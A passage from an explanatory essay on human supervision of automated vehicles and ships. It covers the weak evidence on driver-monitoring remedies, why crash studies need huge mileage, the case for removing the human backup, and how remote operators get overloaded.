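Most of these remedies have been tested for their effects on attention or behaviour, and it is unknown whether any of them reduces accidents. Manual practice and staged failures improved people's monitoring in laboratories, and varied training improved pilots' responses in a simulator. Driver monitoring changes where people look and how quickly they respond to alerts. The evidence for shared steering is based on what owners say they would do. The best evidence of fewer crashes is for automatic emergency braking, which does not depend on the driver's attention.

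This gap exists partly because accidents are rare. Suppose cars with ordinary driver monitoring crash once per million miles, and a better system reduces this by 20%. A study would need about 350 million miles with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At that rate, the 12,000 miles in the Tesla study would include about 0.01 crashes on average. Only carmakers and insurers have enough data for such a comparison, and they would need to know which system was on at the time of each crash. NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to record this, along with the alerts they gave the driver.

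When engineers fix a specific design fault, by contrast, they can show directly that the old failure no longer occurs, as Airbus did after Qantas 72. They cannot tell from such a test how many other faults remain.

### Removing the human backup

If people are so poor at catching rare failures, it may be better not to rely on them. In the earlier model of supervision, an operator who can override the automation adds risk once the automation's failure rate falls low enough. Relying on people may also be unfair, because an operator who gets control back two seconds before a crash can do little to prevent it. Goedicke and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent.

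Waymo's crash record shows that removing the driver can work on city streets, and driverless trains have worked for much longer. Feary and Roth attribute such successes to surroundings that designers can describe, control and anticipate. For example, a railway can fence off its track and put doors on its platforms. Success with trains is little evidence that crewless ships would work, because a shipowner cannot control a waterway like the Singapore Strait in this way.

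A system with no operator on board still depends on people, including its designers, who can make errors. In the IMO's highest category of ship automation, there is no crew on board, but Zhang and colleagues expect staff on shore to monitor the ship and intervene when the automation fails. These staff can also be out of the loop, and they can make errors, as Waymo's remote assistant did with the school bus in Austin.

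Remote staff can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. If one assistant looks after 20 cars, and each needs three minutes of help every two hours, the assistant is busy half the time. But if a power cut stops all 20 cars at once, the last one waits 57 minutes for help. A company that set its staffing by the average number of calls would have too few people for such an event.
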